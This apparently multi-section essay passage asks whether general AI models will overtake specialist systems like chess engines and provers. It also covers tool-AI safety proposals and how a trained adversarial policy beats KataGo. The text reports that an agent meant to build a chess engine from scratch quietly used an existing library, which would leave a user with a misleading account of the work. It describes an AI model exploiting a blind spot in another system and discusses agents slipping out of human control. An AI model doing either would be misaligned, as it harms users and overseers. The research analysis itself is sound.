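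Card games were harder because the program must also guess which cards the opponent holds. Gemini needed about four attempts to write a correct simulator for a simple form of poker, but failed to write one for gin rummy in 500 attempts. The search player still did well at gin rummy, mainly because Gemini often forfeited when it chose the moves itself, so the count of nine games slightly overstates the search player's performance.

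A simulator can pass the checks and still lack a rule that matters in competent play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) first confirmed the advantage of search, which won 29–1 at Connect Four against the same model playing directly. It then used a small war game with a tie-break rule that decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of those between competent players. A simulator without this rule could pass every check based on random games. A player that used this simulator to search scored 40.4 per cent against one that searched with the true rules, compared with the 49.5 per cent expected of an equal player.

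Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from such a gap:

expected harm = cost in play × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule, and N is the number of games used for checking. The second factor is the chance that none of them triggers it. In the war game, the harm from the missing rule was 9.1 percentage points and r was 0.025. With 20 games, the checks would miss the rule 60 per cent of the time, for an expected harm of about 5.5 points. With 100 games, they would miss it 8 per cent of the time, for an expected harm of 0.7 points. If only one random game in a thousand triggered a rule, checking 100 games would still miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

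More examples did not solve the problem. The models translated the rules they were given but never inferred the missing one from recorded play. Checks based on skilled play can at least detect such errors. In a different game, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a strong player's game exposed a faulty simulator.

Writing a simulator is easier for the general model than building a complete engine, because the search algorithm already exists. The search can start as soon as the simulator works, whereas an AlphaZero-style program must train first. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) extends the simulator-writing approach to smaller language models.

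### Has the generalist won?

Those who answer no can point out that once Sable is installed, its moves come from a search and a chess-only network, and it would play just as well if Claude no longer existed. In the code world model experiments, Gemini did worse at Connect Four when it chose the moves itself than when it left them to a search. Similarly, people didn't credit Deep Blue's engineers with the machine's chess rating.

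The argument for crediting the general model with the specialist's play is that the user asked for a strong player and got one. Building a specialist used to require a team of experts for each new game. If one general model can produce specialists for chess, Connect Four and newly invented games, it has a breadth that none of those specialists has. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 also changed the results substantially, which suggests that the general model's own ability matters.

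The second argument is right about who deserves credit for the program, but a general model that writes an engine is competing with human programmers, and its own ability to choose chess moves hardly matters. In *YATT*, Matovic proposed a test in which an AI must write a chess engine and outperform, in order of difficulty, non-programmers, average chess programmers and the best chess programmers.

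Acher and Jézéquel's agents easily pass the lowest grade. Two of their engines also beat Rustic, a solid human-written engine rated 1820, so the middle grade is at least within reach. Sable is far stronger, but its development depended on a person's judgement. No general model has passed the highest grade, since Stockfish is still much stronger than Sable, and the best StarCraft bots beat anything a model has written in an hour.

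### When the program is in the training data

A model trained on the source code of a strong engine might reproduce it from memory. That would be much like calling an existing engine, except that the engine would be stored in the model's weights. The user would still get a strong program, but its strength would be poor evidence that the model could write a strong program for a game that has no existing engine.

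Chess programmers already worry about copying. In *About Obsidian*, Szots, who tests engines for CCRL, argues that a very strong engine that suddenly appears and is soon abandoned is usually derived from someone else's. Acher and Jézéquel therefore searched their engines for imported chess libraries and for distinctive numbers and names from well-known programs. Of the 29 engines that the agents were supposed to write from scratch, 27 showed no sign of copying.

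The other two relied on existing chess libraries. One, a Rust engine, used a library for the rules but had its own search and evaluation. The other was meant to be written in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but its early drafts used a Python library to play chess and CSS only to draw the board. An agent asked to write a program can thus call an existing one instead, and the user may not notice without reading the code.

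The 27 others still draw heavily on published chess knowledge. Eleven engines used a shortcut that skips captures that could not rescue a bad position even if they gained about a queen. All eleven set the threshold between 900 and 950 centipawns, as in the Chess Programming Wiki. The agents apparently learned the techniques from public sources and wrote new code for them. Human programmers do the same, as Stockfish's developers did when they adopted a network design from shogi.

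The games that Lehrach and colleagues invented provide better evidence of what a model can do without a program to copy, though the search method was still a standard one. Self-play makes a model less dependent on existing programs in a different way. AlphaZero's method is widely described, but the weights of the Connect Four networks did not exist until the agents trained them. A specialist trained this way can become stronger than any program its builder has read, if the builder can write a correct simulator and has enough computing power to generate the games.

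## The claim that generality always wins, premise by premise

People who expect general AI systems to overtake every specialist usually cite the field's history, but that history is mostly about methods rather than trained systems. Broad approaches that use a lot of computing have repeatedly beaten narrow, hand-crafted ones, yet a general method can still produce a specialist system, as it did with AlphaZero.

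### Methods and systems

In May 2022, soon after DeepMind presented Gato, one of its creators, Nando de Freitas, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints the thread. De Freitas listed the remaining work that he thought would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as making models bigger, safer and more efficient and giving them better memory. AGI is roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can. He made no prediction about specialists in the thread, and an AGI in this sense could still lose to Stockfish at chess, as every human does.

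De Freitas was responding to an opinion piece by a writer at The Next Web, who had compared Gato to a games console with 600 stored games and considered it a bundle of narrow models rather than a general one. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gato's earlier training helped it learn a new block-stacking task, whereas storing one game on a console doesn't help it run another. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the reliance on deep learning, called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and objected that Gato was as unreliable as its predecessors.

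De Freitas also wrote that "Rich Sutton is right too", referring to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay in which Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if available computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and can even hinder further progress, while methods that can use more computing keep improving.

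In one experiment with a chess language model, each doubling of search added about 51 Elo points. A hand-made improvement that added 100 points would therefore equal about two doublings. If the price of computing halved every two years, a rival could catch up in about four years just by searching more, at the same cost.

Sutton singles out search and learning as the two methods that can use computing power almost without limit. In his essay's first example, Deep Blue, a machine with special hardware and software that could only play chess, defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. The second example is Go, where he credits search and self-play. AlphaZero therefore supports Sutton about as well as any system could. So does Stockfish, whose developers eventually replaced their hand-written evaluation with a learned one.

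The Gato paper cites Sutton's essay for its remark that generic *models* have tended to overtake specialised approaches. Sutton's examples don't establish this. The statistical speech recognisers that beat hand-built ones, for instance, could still only recognise speech.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, accepts Sutton's lesson but rejects general systems as a goal. It distinguishes knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts their structure, but the program will still benefit from working only on proteins. This seems right about AlphaZero, which needed almost no human chess knowledge but learned by playing a very large number of chess games.

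LeCun had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast in December 2025. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered that this was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis and Elon Musk argued that brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess by computer standards. Both sides could be right, since a learner that could eventually master any task may still lose to a specialist given the same amount of time.

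### Five versions of the claim

"Generality always wins" can mean at least five things, and different evidence would refute each.

| Version | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The best system at every task is general now | One task at which a specialist is ahead in a fair test |
| The best system at every task will be general eventually | A task at which nothing can beat the specialist, or a missed deadline |
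| A general system does at least as well at equal cost | A specialist that gets the same result for less |
| A general system with tools can match any specialist | A task at which it still loses, whatever tools it may use |
| General systems win overall, even if they lose some tasks | Specialists doing most of the work that people value |

Chess alone shows that the best system for a task is not always a general one today. It also refutes the claim about equal cost, at least for today's models. A game can cost more than $15 with a frontier model, while Stockfish is free and wins on an ordinary computer. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends this argument to language models trained for one domain. It argues that if specialisation gives them abilities that generalists cannot practically match with similar computing, AGI may be just one possible design for AI and not its highest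 form.

Waiting cannot disprove the prediction that general systems will *eventually* be best at everything, because a supporter can answer every defeat with "not yet". A prediction with a deadline could turn out false, such as "By the end of 2030, a general model without a chess engine will beat Stockfish on equal hardware".

The claim about tools depends on whether the specialist counts as a tool. If it does, the claim is nearly true by definition, because a general model that can run Stockfish will play as well as Stockfish. If the model has to build its own engine, the claim is so far false for chess, because the engines that general models have written are far weaker than Stockfish, even with a person directing the work.

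To decide who wins *overall*, one has to choose how much each task counts. Suppose a generalist beats the specialists by one point on each of 99 tasks and loses by 50 points at chess. With equal weights, it is ahead on average:

(99 × 1 − 50) / 100 = 0.49 points

If chess counts for 5 per cent of the total, the generalist is behind by 1.55 points (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50). Few people would give chess that much weight, so this version of the claim could be true even if specialists always stay ahead at chess.

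Some definitions make the claim almost impossible to refute. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) proposes that an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules, each excellent within its own area, would count as genuine general intelligence. Every victory by a specialist could then count as a victory for generality. Conversely, *AI Must Embrace Specialization* treats the success of large models that send each query to only part of their weights as evidence for specialisation.

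A more useful test is whether the tasks were trained together. A network that learns all its tasks in one training run is a generalist, even if different parts of it handle different tasks. A program that forwards chess questions to Stockfish and protein questions to AlphaFold is general only in choosing which tool to use. It also can't handle a task nobody has built a module for, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved puzzle games it had never seen.

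### The argument and a simple model of it

Supporters of the prediction about the future can argue from three premises:

1. Skills transfer from one task to another.
2. Money and computing power gather in general models.
3. General models can absorb the techniques of specialists.

Therefore general models will overtake specialists.

A crude model shows how transfer and money work together. Suppose a developer spends a total training effort B on a general model, divided equally among N tasks. Effort on one task also helps each of the others, but only at a fraction t of its full value. The useful effort on any one task is then

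B/N + t · (B − B/N)

Suppose a chess specialist gets 1 unit of training effort, and a general model gets 1,000 units spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, including chess. With no transfer between tasks, the general model also has 1 unit of useful effort on chess. If t, the share of effort on other tasks that carries over to chess, is 1 per cent, it has 1 + 0.01 × 999, or about 11 units. A large budget can thus make even weak transfer valuable. But if training on other tasks interferes with chess, t is negative, and a value of −0.05 per cent would halve the useful effort.

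The model leaves out that a specialist's developers can increase their own budget, and that extra training may be worth less than the ability to search while playing.

### Do skills transfer?

OpenAI's reasoning models provide some of the best support for transfer. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach its o-series models to work through hard problems before answering. The models improved at both programming contests and ordinary software work. On 500 real software problems, o1 scored 8.6 percentage points higher than its earlier preview version, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. OpenAI concludes that better reasoning carries over to real-world tasks. But o3 also had much more training than o1, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from transfer.

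The objection is that tasks also compete. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* describes negative transfer, in which tasks pull a network's weights in different directions or use up its limited capacity. It also appeals to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, if every string of 0s and 1s is equally likely, any rule for predicting the next digit will be right half the time.

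The theorem is weak evidence against today's general models, because people don't ask them to solve every possible problem. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure. Checking one's work helps in programming, mathematics and chess, and knowing English helps with almost anything people write down. Negative transfer is a better objection, since researchers have measured it in networks trained on several games.

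One reply is that larger networks have more room for unrelated skills, and general ways of working may transfer even if knowledge does not. Chess partly supports this. Reasoning models became much better at chess even though, as far as is known, their developers made no great effort to teach it to them. Their gains were still much smaller than what a chess network learns from billions of scored positions.

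### Where the money goes

A general model can earn money from millions of users with different needs, so its developer can afford a training run that no chess company could. The model can also use more data. Reed and colleagues note that a single network can learn from anything that can be turned into a sequence of tokens.

However, a specialist may not need that much money. Volunteers build Stockfish, for example. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* argues that users will abandon models that are too costly or not accurate enough in the domains that matter to them, as customers abandon a firm that does many things badly. Rich laboratories also build specialists. DeepMind used about 80,000 chip-days for the main training phase of AlphaProof, which only proves theorems.

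Supporters of general models can reply that one training run is cheaper than thousands. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, a specialist costs $1 million to train and a general model costs $1 billion. (These are round numbers for illustration.) The specialists would cost $10 billion in total, so the general model saves $9 billion, or $900,000 per task. If each use of the general model costs 10 cents more than a use of the specialist, that saving lasts for

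$900,000 / $0.10 = 9 million uses per task

Specialists have an advantage only on tasks that are repeated often enough. A general model is therefore likely to take over a very large number of uncommon tasks, while specialists keep a few that machines repeat billions of times. Evaluating chess positions is an extreme example.

### Absorbing the specialist's techniques

OpenAI tested the third premise directly with the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It first built a specialist, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on programming. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. OpenAI's software ran them on test inputs the model had also generated, grouped programs with identical outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

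The later model o3 did better without this machinery. OpenAI had it attempt each problem 1,024 times and submitted the 50 attempts that had used the most computation.

| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest site | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without selection software | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi with selection software | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. Choosing 50 of o1-ioi's programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-designed selection added nearly 60 points, but moving to o3 added more than 180. OpenAI also found that o3 had learned a similar trick by itself. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the outputs of the two.

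The result shows that a general model can replace a specialist's hand-made strategy, but the comparison between o3 and o1-ioi wasn't equal. OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute and did not build a specialist version of it.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) suggests that such a version would have been even better. The researchers first experimented with a general training procedure for contest problems. One of their models scored 304 points without reinforcement learning on code, and 502 after five rounds of extra computation at test time. They then used what they learned to build a system specifically for IOI 2026, which beat the highest human score when they tested it live during the contest.

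In programming, new general models may continue to overtake existing specialists and then serve as the base for new ones. Each specialist would lead only briefly before a general model overtook it, but new specialists would keep appearing.

A model can learn to write a slow checking program from a few examples, since the technique takes only a few lines of code. Chess engines are harder for a general model to reproduce, because a model that reasons in words cannot search as fast as Stockfish.

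The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because specialists can also benefit from progress in general models. Claude wrote most of a strong chess engine, and the system that passed the best human at IOI 2026 began as a language model. To overtake a specialist, a general model must also improve faster than the specialist does, and the specialist's performance must leave room for improvement.

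### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can check every step exactly. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. If specialists had a permanent advantage wherever exact search is possible, we would expect them to dominate mathematics too.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. The "position" is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove, and a "move" is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search tries the tactics in Lean.

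AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into several subgoals, AlphaProof must complete all of them, whereas a chess player only needs one good move. Hubert and colleagues therefore give the position the value of its hardest subgoal. If one subgoal needs three more steps and another needs seven, the value is −7 rather than the sum, −10. This focuses the search on the subgoal most likely to delay the proof.

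At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind specialist, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned a silver medallist's score, but they needed days of computing, whereas human contestants have nine hours.

A year later, general-purpose reasoning models from Google and OpenAI did better. They solved five of the six problems and reached gold-medal level, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Each scored 35 of 42 points, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to an AFP report published in The Standard as *AI catches up with humans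 to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

| Contest | System | Result | General? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Silver level | No |
| IMO 2025 | Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models | Gold level, 35 of 42 | Yes |
| IMO 2025 | Aristotle, by the start-up Harmonic | Gold level | No |
| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | A language model, of unclear breadth |
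| IMO 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 of 42 | Unclear |

Specialists have not fallen far behind. Aristotle combines a proof-searching model, AlphaZero-style tree search and a second system that reasons informally. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two agents built for Lean, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Another, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11.

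General and specialist systems tied in an informal test on the IMO 2026 problems. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, the start-up behind AxiomProver. All four got the full 42 marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), so the test can't be used to rank them.

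Research problems are a harder test, and no specialist prover has a record on them comparable to that of OpenAI's models. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and OpenAI published a Lean-checked version of the proof.

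OpenAI had not released the model behind the October manuscripts, so outsiders could not test how well it did on other tasks. But it evidently didn't need a separate search program for each problem. This is probably the strongest evidence that general systems can win in a domain where answers can be checked exactly.

### How mathematics differs from chess

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, while a step in a proof can be almost any line of text. It might introduce a new function or an auxiliary claim that appears nowhere in the problem. AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic, so its network has to propose a few, and the search misses any good idea the network doesn't propose.

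Good suggestions therefore matter more than the number of steps examined. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with vastly more search. Raising the computing per problem 360-fold, from two chip-minutes to 12 chip-hours, added only a little over 10 percentage points on two sets of hard problems.

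People have also written down much of what a mathematician needs. Textbooks explain why a method works and when to try it, and a language model can apply the same idea to a new problem. AlphaZero needed no human games, but even AlphaProof was first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. A general model is trained on far more text, and can use an idea from physics or computer science that a small prover may not have learned.

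Finally, a chess program can always practise by playing itself again from the same starting position, but a mathematical prover needs interesting statements to prove. Hubert and colleagues found that people had written far too few of these in Lean, so they used a version of Gemini, a general model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Even a bad translation was useful as long as it was a valid statement, because AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

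For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. This raised its success rate by another 15 percentage points compared with the 12-hour search, but took hundreds of chip-days per problem. Self-play gives a chess program much the same benefit automatically, because an opponent of equal strength is neither too easy nor too hard.

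Exact checking is not enough to keep specialists ahead of general models in mathematics, because general models can use Lean too. Chess engines stay ahead because trying a move takes almost no computation, the number of moves is small, and the engines can produce their own training data.

### The performance ceiling

In a game with a perfect strategy, no system can do better than a perfect specialist. Suppose two players play each opening twice, swapping colours between games. If the opening is worth v to White with best play, a perfect player gets at least v as White and at least −v as Black, for a total of at least zero. Its opponent can therefore score no more than 50 per cent, however intelligent it is.

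Computers solved draughts (checkers) in 2007, as 瓦砾村夫 (2026) mentions in *国际象棋网站实习生在线霸凌马斯克，百万网友围观*, and the result with best play is a draw. A future general system can therefore equal a program that plays the solution but never beat it. This refutes the strict prediction that the best system at every task will eventually be general, unless a tie counts as a win.

Stockfish is not perfect yet. Its developers report that version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56 per cent against it. No player could score 56 per cent against a perfect one, so version 18 must still have been losing some games it could have drawn.

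The room above a strong specialist may nevertheless be small. Assume that chess is a draw with best play and that a specialist makes a losing mistake in a fraction p of its games. An opponent that punishes every such mistake and makes none itself scores

p + (1 − p)/2 = ½ + p/2

If p is 2 per cent, the opponent scores 51 per cent, a lead of about 7 Elo points. A general system could then use an enormous amount of computing to become the world's best chess player by a margin few people would notice.

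Research mathematics has no such ceiling, because there are always more theorems to prove. A general model or a specialist that falls behind there can still overtake the other.

### Playing chess and solving it

People often confuse superhuman play with perfect play. In September 2026 Elon Musk wrote that chess "will be fully solved one day", like checkers. Chess.com replied that solving chess would mean mapping every possible game, and that there are some 40 orders of magnitude more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. Musk answered that there are about 40 orders of magnitude fewer legal *positions* than atoms.

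Gomez (2026) points out in *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* that Musk and Chess.com were counting different things. There are around 10^120 possible games but only about 4.6 × 10^44 legal positions, since many games pass through the same position. With the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, Chess.com's comparison is about right, and Musk's is a few orders of magnitude too generous.

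A solution to chess would not have to cover every game, contrary to Chess.com's claim. A proof that White can at least draw, for example, needs only one good move for White in each position, along with every reply by Black. But Musk's smaller number is still enormous. At 500 million positions a second, Stockfish would take about 3 × 10^28 years to visit every legal position once. A proof could skip most of them, though nobody knows how many.

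Musk also predicted that a superintelligence would "solve and compress" chess in ways that people could not comprehend, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com*. In principle, a short mathematical argument might replace an immense search, and general models have lately become very good at finding mathematical arguments. But there may be no short argument to find, because chess has irregular rules and most of its positions have no obvious pattern.

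If a general system solved chess first, it still wouldn't gain a lasting lead over specialists, because anyone with a usable form of the solution could put it into a small program that only plays chess. The two systems would then draw every game, or the same colour would win every game. A system can play better than its rivals without solving chess. Stockfish beats every human without a solution, and a general model could also overtake Stockfish without one.

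### When a specialist's lead should last

The cases of chess, programming and mathematics suggest five conditions that favour a specialist. The table applies them to chess, mathematics and the control of fusion plasmas.

| Condition | Chess | Plasma control | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a step is cheap and its result reliable | Yes | Roughly, in a simulator | Reliable, but costlier |
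| The system can generate its own practice | Yes | Yes | Only with a supply of problems |
| Written knowledge adds little | Yes | Mostly | No |
| The task stays the same for years | Yes | For one machine | No |
| Answers must come faster than a general model can think | In fast games | Yes | No |

Reliable trials that take few resources matter most when a specialist's lead comes from search. Even a general model with better judgement may not overcome such a lead, because the specialist's developers can copy much of that judgement into a faster program.

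Specialists also have an advantage in tasks that require very fast decisions. A plasma controller has a ten-thousandth of a second for each decision, so the program that makes it has to be small. A general model may one day design and train that program, but is unlikely to replace it.

A lead that rests mainly on human effort or special data is less secure. The selection software for o1-ioi provided such a lead, and o3 made that software unnecessary within months. AlphaFold's lead is harder to predict. It lacks two of a chess engine's advantages, because protein structure has no fast, exact simulator and a program can't generate experimental structures by playing against itself. But little of what AlphaFold learned is available in ordinary text. A general model would probably have to train on much the same structural data to match it, and its developers would need a reason to do that when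 they could let the model call AlphaFold.

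## What a lasting specialist lead would mean for AI safety

Stockfish plays chess far better than any person and does nothing else. Some researchers and campaigners hope to get most of the benefits of AI from systems that each do a limited job, without building general systems that people might lose control of. Wherever specialists continue to outperform generalists, this approach sacrifices no performance. Experience with game engines partly supports this hope, but it also shows that a narrow system can be superhuman and still fail in ways a beginner would avoid.

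### The proposal

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) examines how developers produce AI systems and what those systems do, and it objects to the habit of picturing a very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. In the report's account, AI systems mostly provide services by performing tasks. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and a third might test the designs. Together they could gradually automate everything people do, so general intelligence would belong to the whole collection and not to any one system.

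In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes deciding which AI systems to build based on their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these, such as a bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable). In Aguirre's view, systems with two need careful management, and nobody should build a system with all three. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, argues that this combination is what could let machines replace people.

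Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", which includes both narrow systems and general models that answer questions without acting on their own. Aguirre argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Physicists, for example, need better instruments more than they need an artificial colleague. Aguirre accepts that delaying general AI would postpone some cures, but argues that society could still get its benefits later, whereas it may not recover from a disaster.

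Campaigners restated the idea in 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which more than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed, calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", but does not require them to be narrow. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI* comes closer to calling for narrow tools by arguing for "purpose-built" ones under human control, according to the notes to Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The launch announcement, which Donline (2026) reposted, also promises liability rules that would give companies a financial reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents.

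### What game engines add to the case

Game engines reach superhuman skill without broad knowledge or ambitions. Stockfish evaluates only pieces and squares, so it cannot plan around its opponent's feelings or the computer's off switch. The LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology* describes agency as a spectrum, with a chess program having a limited amount because it can only make moves that serve the game.

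But game-playing engines are poor examples of tools, if a tool is a system that only gives advice. AlphaZero learned by reinforcement, plans ahead and acts to defeat an opponent. It is harmless because its only actions are moves on a board. A racing drone's controller is about as narrow, but it could injure someone. Aguirre makes a similar concession in comparing a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but has no plans of its own, and an uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger.

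### Work without a scoreboard

One objection is that specialists have their most secure leads in tasks with exact rules and simulators that take little compute, and most valuable work has neither. A system learning to manage a hospital couldn't practise the job millions of times overnight, and people may disagree for years about whether a decision was good.

Even a task that sounds narrow may need broad knowledge. Aguirre gives self-driving cars as an example. A fairly small system can drive reasonably well, but one reliable enough for public roads needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, including that a child may follow a ball into the street.

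Aguirre replies that there are many designs between fully narrow and fully general. A developer could use half of its computing power to train a general model and the other half to train that model further on a few tasks, which would combine superhuman skill at those tasks with roughly human general ability. This is a sensible way to build a driving system, but it still requires building a general model.

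Another reply is that people can supply the general understanding and leave the well-defined parts to machines. The benefit depends on how much of the work machines can take over. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and specialist tools make half of it ten times faster. The project then takes 5 + 50 = 55 days. If the tools cover 90 per cent of the work, it takes 9 + 10 = 19 days. Even infinitely fast tools could not get it below 50 days in the first case or 10 in the second. It is therefore plausible that tools could eventually provide "almost everything", but much less plausible that they could do so quickly.

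### Who connects the tools

Someone must also choose the tools, pass results from one to the next and decide what to do with the answer. If people do all of this, they become the slowest part of the system. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each of GPT-6 Astra's 3,336 tool calls in *Portal* would have added nearly 28 hours to its 24-hour run. To avoid such delays, people will be tempted to give the job to a general agent.

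The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, predicts that systems that act and learn from the results will outcompete systems that only compute and advise. He expects agents to be more intelligent, efficient and valuable because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Acting might improve a system's thinking as well as its speed. AlphaZero's search, for example, works only if it chooses well which positions to examine.

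*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a very capable advisory system for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may be to put the system in charge. This is because the system is itself one of the resources available. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, argues that training for effectiveness tends to make AI systems behave more like agents, and that companies encourage this because their customers want it.

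Defenders of tool AI can answer that most of a modern system's ability may come from training on fixed data, and that making it an agent adds little. In that case, people could use most of that ability without letting the system act. The success of reinforcement learning in recent reasoning models is evidence against this, although those models were also first trained on a huge amount of text.

Aguirre proposes building composite systems from parts that people can monitor. No part would be close to general intelligence, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. Drexler had a similar structure in mind. But if the company running such a system lets it choose its own next step, the system combines all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart. The safety of the design therefore depends on people continuing to make the important decisions even after it becomes cheaper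 to let the system make them.

Gwern's argument is a prediction about what people will choose to build, and laws can change that choice. Aviation regulators accept slower and more expensive procedures for safety, and the 2026 proposals on legal responsibility would similarly make autonomy more expensive. The proposals would work only if most countries with capable developers adopted something similar, which doesn't depend on how strong chess engines are.

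### Specialists that come from generalists

Developers have mostly adapted large general models since 2019, when training a new model for each task seemed the natural approach. General models can now also write specialist programs, including a strong chess engine. If they become the cheapest source of new specialist systems, a society that gave up general models would also lose some of its specialist systems.

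Specialists' dependence on general models need not last, because a finished specialist runs without the model that wrote it. A government could in principle allow general models only up to a fixed level of capability and use them to build specialists. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb's view that models at the level of GPT-4 were already enough for 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Such a policy is coherent, but it isn't an alternative to general AI, because it relies on general AI up to a limit. It also becomes less attractive whenever a new task appears that the permitted models can't build a specialist for.

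### How the best Go programs lose

The objections so far concern whether narrow systems can do enough. A different problem is that even a system that is superhuman at its one task can have a serious weakness, as experiments with Go programs found.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the attacker, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's network responded to any position but could not inspect its weights, and its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. The results depended on how many simulations KataGo ran before each move:

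| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search makes KataGo harder to beat in this way, but no practical amount solves the problem.

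The attacker is a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it into positions where KataGo fails to see that a large ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the group. Elo ratings place players in a single order, so they cannot represent a cycle in which KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo.

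People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Others have since used the same approach to beat several more leading Go programs.

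KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, from the kind of positions the attacker exploited. The original attacker then won almost no games. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against an updated KataGo running 4,096 simulations.

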